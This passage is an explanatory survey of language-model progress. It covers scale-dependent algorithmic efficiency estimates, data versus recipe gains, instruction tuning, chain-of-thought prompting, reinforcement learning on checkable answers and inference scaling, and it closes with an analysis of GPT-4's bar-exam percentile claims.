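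Most of the table is extrapolated. The team reports that the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times less to get within 2.5. According to the fitted line, an LSTM would need about $8\times10^{17}$ FLOP to get within 2.5, but the largest one in the experiment used roughly $10^{17}$ by the $6ND$ rule, so even the figure of 29 seems to rely on extending the LSTM's line.

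Earlier in 2025, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the most important innovations depend on scale. They estimated from the original translation results that the transformer's gain was 20 to 50, and they tested smaller changes on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. Two more efficient forms of attention hurt the smaller model, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67, but barely hurt the larger one, with gains of 0.96 and 0.93. A combination of three changes that they had classed as independent of scale gained 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger, which does not fit that label well. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gain of 0.96 also looks wrong, because that attention method ended with a clearly lower loss than the unmodified model, which should give a gain above 1 by the team's definition.

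### Rebuilding the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their lines to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 according to Epoch AI's trend. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction, which gave models more data for their size, contributes a factor of 3.7. The remaining changes contribute a combined factor of 2.6, which includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes, transformers and the Chinchilla correction, make up 88% of the total.

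The Chinchilla correction is scale-dependent for a different reason. The older advice from Kaplan and colleagues gives models too little data, and the shortfall grows with the budget. With $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a developer following that advice would train a model of 50 billion parameters on only 43 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 from the Chinchilla formula with its published constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants give about 2.4. The total would stay the same, because Gundlach's team measured the transformers with a sensible amount of data and worked backwards to the older advice. The factor for the move to transformers would rise from 352 to about 550.

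The total gain of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better training text, better token lists, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. They average their gain over the eleven years from 2012 and get 2.1 times a year, but the 22,000-fold estimate covers only the nine years from 2014. Over nine years, the two totals work out to 2.5 and 3.0 times a year, so they are closer than the paper suggests.

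### How the reference method changes the rate

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older design is the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then changes only the training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design needs half as much compute as a dense transformer at any scale. Its gain over dense transformers therefore stays at 2, while its gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale.

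Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% describes how much more compute the developer would have needed with LSTMs, which nobody still planned to use. It doesn't reflect any improvement to the transformer. A statistical study comparing old and new models would still count it as algorithmic progress, even though the developer invented nothing after the first year.

For the same reason, progress looks much slower at a fixed, small amount of compute. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers with large budgets therefore gained far more from the same published methods than developers with small budgets.

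The growth rate of zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts designs save a constant factor of compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the saving grows with compute. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts for each token, they predicted a saving of more than sevenfold at $10^{22}$ FLOP. To check this, they trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, though the dense model used about seven times as much compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of the progress depended on scale. Replacing their factor of 2 with 7 would close about two thirds of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale, but such finely divided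 designs became common only after 2023, when the historical estimate ends.

### How far the exponents can be trusted

The reconstruction extends lines measured up to about $10^{17}$ FLOP across another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the historical estimate, calls an earlier version of this step "heroically extrapolating". Over that distance, a small error in the exponents can change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the historical figure of 22,000. When they changed the exponents without fixing any measured point, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but many of those lines would not fit the experiments.

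The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the transformer's, because researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at different sizes and have published very little about doing the same with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs and found that one LSTM layer worked better than two. They also removed dropout, which lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they kept other settings from a 2017 study of much smaller datasets. For example, they updated the LSTM's weights using sequences of 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the transformer. The team acknowledges that it could not rule out that better settings would make the LSTM's line steeper.

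Poor tuning can easily produce a false gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten newer alternatives to AdamW, many of which were supposed to make training 1.4 to 2 times as efficient. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW itself twice as efficient. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as efficient as a well-tuned AdamW, and in models of 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as efficient. When a gain shrinks with model size, experiments on small models overstate the gain for larger ones.

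Some evidence points to the opposite error. In the discussion of a blog post by Beren Millidge, one commenter pointed out that a public project had applied much the same changes to a 124-million-parameter model and gained a factor of about 10, compared with 3 to 4 in the tiny transformer. The comparison is loose because the project competed on training time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions that the project gained 9% just by installing a newer version of its software, which saves time but no FLOP.

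Even if the exponents are right, they describe the kind of LSTM that existed before 2017. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares dense transformers with a redesigned LSTM that can process the tokens of a training text in parallel. Between $2.8\times10^{18}$ and $8.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute. The training texts were 8,192 tokens long, enough for attention to use a noticeable share of the transformer's compute. Carrying a memory from token to token therefore does not prevent good scaling, and part of the transformer's large gain over the older LSTM came from better design and tuning in general rather than from attention.

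### Newer models or newer data

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training text. Millidge had argued in the blog post that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, and had proposed testing this by training an old and a new design on both old and new text. Researchers published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which cover the network design and training settings, ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web collection. They trained models on the combinations of recipe and text, using between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP.

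A model does better on text that resembles its training text, so loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text. The researchers instead used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, training on the newest text instead of the oldest reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and using the newest recipe instead of the oldest reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

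The researchers also measured the newest text and recipe together and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44 times, so the gains overlap, much like the components in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. The researchers considered the gains mostly independent because the sum of one effect for each recipe and one for each text collection explained 88% of the variation in test scores. That result covers scores at a single compute budget, with one training run per combination, and does not guarantee that the compute savings multiply.

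The choice of tests probably favoured the data. The makers of UltraFineWeb selected pages with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model's performance, and such text is likely to suit short questions about general knowledge. The Pile, an older collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, although that material might well help with other tasks. The researchers expect that tests of programming or problem-solving would give very different results.

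Filtering may also matter less in large training runs. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a 670-million-token sample of a raw web crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text after many passes through it. A strict filter leaves so little text that a large model soon learns all it can from it, while it can still learn more from the raw sample. For the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, however, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake a moderately filtered version only at about $10^{30}$ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the estimated compute of Grok 4, so filtering was probably still worthwhile for every model trained by 2025, though less so than in a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP.

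The gain of 12 from data cannot simply explain the gap of 6.5 in the reconstruction, because the two were measured differently. The gain from data concerns test scores, while the reconstruction and the historical estimate both concern loss, and text that raises test scores may do little to reduce loss on a fixed set of articles. One of Gundlach's co-authors made the same point in the discussion of Millidge's post and added that the team had never claimed that data must explain the remainder.

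### Whether the experiments contradict the historical estimates

For large models, the experiments mostly explain the historical estimates. They yield a factor of several thousand by 2023, which is close enough to the estimated 22,000 given how uncertain both figures are. Epoch AI considers scale dependence a plausible reason measured progress was so fast, but sees no clean way to compare the numbers because the older estimates did not account for it.

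Ho and colleagues' comparisons of actual models provide a rough check. Their gains of 1.6 to 2 times a year compound to between 7 and 16 times over the four years from 2019. The leading language models were already transformers in 2019, so these comparisons should not include the gain over LSTMs. Without that gain, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives $3.7\times2.6$, or about 10, which is within the range. Part of the agreement may be luck, because not every developer had followed the older scaling advice and many did not use mixture-of-experts designs.

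The experiments contradict the idea that efficiency rose at a steady rate for everyone. For small models, it improved by a factor of less than 100, rather than 22,000. In the reconstruction, most of the progress comes from one design change in 2017 and one correction in 2022, which looked like continuous improvement because compute was rising.

Several of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved little compute but made training more stable, and large runs might fail without them. An experiment that fits on eight graphics cards cannot measure this benefit, because small models seldom fail from instability.

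Outsiders also cannot test methods that developers keep secret. One set of public experiments covers methods published by 2023, and the other covers open recipes up to 2025. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to save compute, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. If the unpublished methods overlap as much as the public ones did, multiplying these factors would greatly overstate their combined effect.

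## From predicting text to following instructions and reasoning

A pretrained language model continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may answer, or it may add more quiz questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions. From 2019 on, developers made such models more useful by choosing the text they continue, training them further and having them write out their reasoning. These methods usually need little extra training compute, and the estimates of pretraining efficiency don't include them.

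### Why predicting text teaches other tasks

A program built for one task, such as translation, estimates the probability of an output given an input. A general-purpose program must also take the task into account, so it has to estimate

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\ \text{task})$$

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary text can express a task, its input and its output. If a text consists of a request to translate, an English sentence and its French version, predicting the French amounts to translating. The pretraining loss covers every token, including those in the French sentence, so a model can fully minimise it only by getting such passages right as well. Whether training would come close enough to that minimum in practice was an open question.

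Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks such as translation. On one page in GPT-2's training data, someone who hates the word "perfume" says that the French "parfum" is somewhat better. OpenAI had tried to remove all non-English pages, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU when translating French into English, though only 5 when translating English into French.

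To get summaries from GPT-2, the team added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. Leaving out this cue lowered the average score by 6.4 points, so the wording of the input did affect which task the model performed. But the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, and GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly.

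### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a larger model would do better. They trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. They then gave the models prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives a model). One prompt was "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:", which the model should continue with "143". Other prompts included solved problems of the same form before the new one. Doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to the parameters, is called in-context learning.

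| Parameters | Two-digit addition, no examples | One example | 50 examples | Trivia questions, no examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 19.7% | 32.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5% | 19.6% | 11.9% | 38.7% | 51.6% |
| 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% | 41.8% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 64.3% | 71.2% |

The trivia scores rise fairly steadily with model size, while addition goes from very poor to perfect as size increases 26-fold. Researchers dispute whether such sudden jumps are real. The 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with 50, so more examples do not always help.

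GPT-3 solved 80.2% of 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. The team found only 17 of them in the training data, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. It got only about one in ten five-digit sums right.

It is less clear whether a model learns a new task from the examples or merely recognises one it met in pretraining. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that it recognises the task. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts it well must infer what these are. The model uses the same kind of inference to work out what the examples in a prompt have in common. They built a small artificial dataset of documents with this kind of consistency, and both transformers and LSTMs trained on it could learn from examples in the prompt.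 Larger models did this better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, so loss alone does not determine this ability.

However, when Brown and colleagues inserted random symbols between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered 8.3% of the words without examples and 67.2% with 100 examples. Such puzzles are rare on the web, so the model probably learned at least part of the task from the prompt.

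### Training a model to follow instructions

Solved examples take up space in every prompt, and most users do not want to write them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to respond to plain requests instead. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for the three-step process that produced these models, called InstructGPT.

The contractors first wrote good responses to a variety of requests. The team then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 requests paired with such responses, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset is called fine-tuning.

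Writing a good response takes much longer than comparing two, so the second step used comparisons. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 requests. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a network that reads a request $x$ and a response $y$ and produces a single score $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training reduces the loss

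$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

The fraction is the probability the reward model assigns to the contractor's choice. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 73%. Training raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's until the probabilities fit the rankings.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote responses to 31,000 further requests, and the reward model scored them. Responses that scored better than expected became more probable, token by token, and the others less probable. In simplified form, training maximises the average of

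$$r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives to a response, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. That term penalises the model for drifting far from where it started. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and without the penalty training would find odd responses that it overrates.

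People preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when the team gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples, so part of the advantage came from GPT-3 being hard to use without one. On tasks where the response should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

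The test favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because the requests came mostly from customers trying out its earlier versions. The contractors' personal tastes are a smaller source of bias, since people who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

The small model also contained less knowledge than the large one. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on many standard language tests, and reinforcement learning made it worse on some, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step removed most of that loss. The training mainly made the model's existing abilities easier to use, which explains why it needed so little compute.

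### Writing out the steps

A transformer performs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, about $2N$ FLOP. If it must answer 47 × 36 at once, the whole multiplication must fit into the computation for one or two tokens. GPT-3 got only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. A model that first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282 has an easier problem at each step, and it can use those results through attention. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought.

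The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes two ways to get a model to reason step by step. The prompt can contain examples with worked solutions, or it can end with "Let's think step by step". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked at how much this helped Google's PaLM models. On two sets of mathematical word problems, adding worked solutions to the prompt raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. The benefit was smaller on most other tests and in newer models.

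### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Prompting can bring out a chain of thought, but it doesn't teach the model to reason better. Human demonstrations of long reasoning are expensive, and a reward model may give high scores to reasoning that only looks convincing. Training is simpler in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests.

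In January 2025 DeepSeek published a model trained this way, DeepSeek-R1, together with its method. The company started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without any demonstrations of reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions. A correct final answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek then calculated how much better or worse each solution was than the rest of its group:

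$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes every token of the correct solutions more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes.

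During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions also grew much longer, although nobody had rewarded length. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, since solutions with these steps were more often correct. But its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples, alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and added general requests scored by reward models.

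| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |

The V3 column describes the finished product, which had its own post-training, so its AIME score is higher than R1-Zero's starting point. Comparing R1-Zero with that score understates the improvement. DeepSeek had also trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier R1-type model, as Anson Ho and Arden Berg note in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

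### More attempts and longer thinking

OpenAI had introduced the first widely known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, but did not publish its method in any detail. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to produce an answer. Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis without figures, and on both, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line. The second chart shows that a model could now do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer.

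Another way to spend inference compute is to try a problem several times. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a probability $p=0.2$ of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 67% for 5 attempts, 89% for 10 and 99% for 20. This helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A programmer can run tests, and a proof checker can verify a proof, but a user with twenty essays has to read them to choose one.

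Without a checker, one can have the model answer a question several times and take the most common answer. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five attempts is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time.

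Real attempts are also far from independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A single attempt by o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems, and a vote among 64 attempts solved 83%. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, voting raised the score from 9.3% to only 13.4%. If GPT-4o's attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, at least one of 64 would have been right 99.8% of the time. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, voting hardly helped o1 (77.3% to 78.0%), and it slightly lowered the score on the biology questions.

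Better selection among attempts helps more. o1 reached 93% on AIME when OpenAI used a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 chosen submissions per problem, compared with 156 if the 50 had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection, because the contest's own tests checked the submissions.

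### What the methods are worth in training compute

Davidson and colleagues converted gains like these into compute-equivalent gains. They searched published results for cases where a smaller model with an improvement beat a larger one without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain.

| Method | Gain in training compute | Extra training | Cost of an answer |
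|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26x on one set of language tests, about 2x on others | none | 5 to 50x |
| Chain of thought in the prompt | over 9x on several tests | none | up to 10x |
| A trained checker choosing among 100 solutions | over 26x on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | over 67x on two tests, about 5x on two others | 10% | unchanged |
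| InstructGPT | over 3,900x at following instructions, none on many tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying two gains, 30 for the demonstrations and 130 for reinforcement learning. The direct comparison between the models with 1.3 and 175 billion parameters supports a factor of about 135, and only for the task OpenAI trained the model to do. A gain can also be large because extra pretraining barely improves the test score, rather than because the method improves it a lot. When Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from a few data points instead of using lower bounds, they got a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of methods. They consider some of these extrapolated estimates implausibly high.

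Ho and Berg made a similar estimate for reasoning models. They fitted a curve to the test scores of OpenAI's ordinary models as a function of pretraining compute, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

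Ho and Berg suggest that the gain from reasoning may exceed the gain from the transformer. It does exceed the older estimate of 9.6 for the transformer, but not the factor of several hundred that the controlled experiments imply for large models. The pairing of reasoning models with their base models is also partly guesswork, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed which model each reasoning model started from. The fitted curve ignores improvements in pretraining, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

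The gain differs greatly between tasks. About a tenth of the tests Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, and most with mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

There is also disagreement about whether such gains belong in estimates of algorithmic efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and on checkable answers among changes that cannot really be expressed as efficiency. But if a small model with this training matches an existing large model without it, the difference in compute is a real saving. For the hardest problems, though, the equivalent large model may be impossible to train because there is not enough text for pretraining.

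### The cost of longer answers

Reasoning saves training compute but uses more inference compute. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning on its "extended thinking" multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain from reasoning to the training and half to the longer thinking, so a tenfold gain would come from roughly a threefold gain in each.

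The alternative, ten times as much pretraining compute, adds less to the cost of each answer. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer would use it to train a model about 3.2 times as large, so each token would cost about 3.2 times as much. An answer with extended thinking costs 20 to 60 times as much as one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same price per token. Reasoning is still the better choice for someone with a few hard problems, and users can turn it off for easy ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that much of the recent progress on difficult tests required more expensive models.

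### How far reinforcement learning scales

The straight lines in OpenAI's charts cannot continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead. In the form given by the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it is

$$r_C=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

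Here $r_C$ is the share of problems solved after $C$ units of reinforcement-learning compute, $r_0$ is the share solved at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $r_0$ at 20%, $A$ at 60%, $B=1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 10,000 GPU-hours, the model solves 40% of problems after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The middle of such a curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, so a developer extrapolating from it could easily expect too much from the next tenfold increase in compute.

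Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare variants of reinforcement learning, and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its performance closely followed a curve fitted to the early part of the run. This is good evidence that a developer can predict the result of a run, at least with a fixed model and set of problems. If the chips were 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and reached 40% utilisation, the run took about $3.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly as much as training GPT-3 and less than a thousandth of the amount estimated for Grok 4.

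Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling, though learning was slower at first. A larger model helped most, needing only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to overtake one with 8 billion parameters. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore support each other. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines the related problem of how best to allocate the compute used to generate attempts.

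In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord is pessimistic about the returns. He reads OpenAI's charts as showing that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference compute. An online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, explains the 10,000 figure. In the o1 chart, 100 times more training raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times more training, which Ord rounds to 10,000. A later chart that includes o1's successor, o3, fits the rounded figure better, since the score rises from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more training.

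Developers could make such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning compute. A tenfold increase adds 9% to a model's total training compute if reinforcement learning makes up 1% of it, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it makes up half. Ord concludes that most further gains from reasoning will have to come from longer answers, which users pay for with each query.

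But a developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer, so the two factors are not directly comparable. Suppose reinforcement learning costs \$1 million and answering users' questions costs \$100 million a year. Then 10,000 times more training would cost \$10 billion, as would a year of 100 times more inference. With a smaller starting budget for training, or with more users, scaling up training would be cheaper than scaling up inference. A participant in the discussion of *o1 a technical primer* similarly argues that the two axes in OpenAI's charts probably cover very different amounts of compute.

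Ord's slope also comes from one developer's charts of one exam, and Khatri and colleagues' results show that the slope depends on the recipe and the model. Developers have a strong incentive to improve both. Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under $10^{26}$ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Leading models kept improving that year without another 10,000-fold increase in training compute, which suggests that developers have succeeded to some extent. Ord could still be right, because Kaplan did not say how much of the compute went into reinforcement learning, and longer answers may account for part of the improvement.

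Progress sped up at about the time these methods spread. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the leading score on its index of many tests rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. The change came some months before o1's release, so reasoning models may not fully explain it. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, though this measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks.

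## Passing professional exams: what the scores measure

GPT-4's result on the American bar exam, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, is probably the best-known evidence that language models had reached a professional standard. The meaning of "passed the bar exam" depends on which questions the model answered, what the pass mark was and who graded the essays. A ranking also depends on the comparison group.

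### How GPT-4 passed the bar exam

Many US states license lawyers with the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a legal memo from a file of documents. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273 points, and 270 is the most common.

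*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part alone. With the best prompt it got 50.3% right, twice the rate of random guessing but not enough to pass. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gave the whole exam to an early version of GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which was based on GPT-3.5:

| Part of the exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (200 points) | 116 | 157 |
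| Essays (120 points) | 60 | 84 |
| Practical tasks (80 points) | 37 | 56 |
| Total (400 points) | 213 | 297 |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's total as 298.

The multiple-choice result is reliable. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right, compared with 68% for the average student. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, repeated the test 50 times and got 75.6%. The prompt made some difference. Accuracy was 70.9% when it only asked for an answer and 79.5% when it included worked examples.

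The written score is less certain. Two of the paper's four authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, graded the answers themselves. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from real candidates, whereas official graders train on a shared set of essays and follow a detailed guide for each question. Martínez points out that nobody knows what scores the sample answers had received. The team also reworded the questions lightly and gave them to GPT-4 one part at a time, which real candidates don't get.

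GPT-4's pass on the bar exam is hard to dispute. It scored 157 points on the multiple-choice section, so it needed 113 on the written section to reach a passing total of 270, and it got 140. Graders gave its written answers an average of 4.2 on a six-point scale, and 3.4 would have been enough.

### Was it in the top tenth?

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. It cited no source for these rankings, and the exam's organisers don't publish any. Martínez found that GPT-4's ranking roughly matches a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

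| Comparison group | Overall | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows, Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and estimated the spread from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore beat

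$$\frac{62-31}{100-31}\approx45\%$$

of those who passed. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which doesn't fit these figures.

The 15th percentile for written work is a rougher estimate. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, although a candidate can pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers. The estimate also assumes the disputed grades are correct. If they were 9 points too high, GPT-4's written work would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates.

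GPT-4 passed the bar exam, did better than most candidates on multiple choice, and scored somewhat above the typical first-time candidate overall. It ranked in the top tenth only when compared with a group made up mostly of people who had failed before. The improvement over GPT-3.5 was still very large, from about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 62nd.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so it is hard to know how much of that improvement came from scale. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 65 times the figure for GPT-3, but there is no comparable figure for GPT-3.5. OpenAI did test the effect of post-training on the multiple-choice parts of a range of other exams, and GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after it. Most of its ability to answer such questions therefore came from pretraining, though the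 test doesn't separate the effect of a larger training run from that of better data or methods. It also left out essays, where a model that follows instructions has an obvious advantage.

### Medical licensing, from ChatGPT to o3

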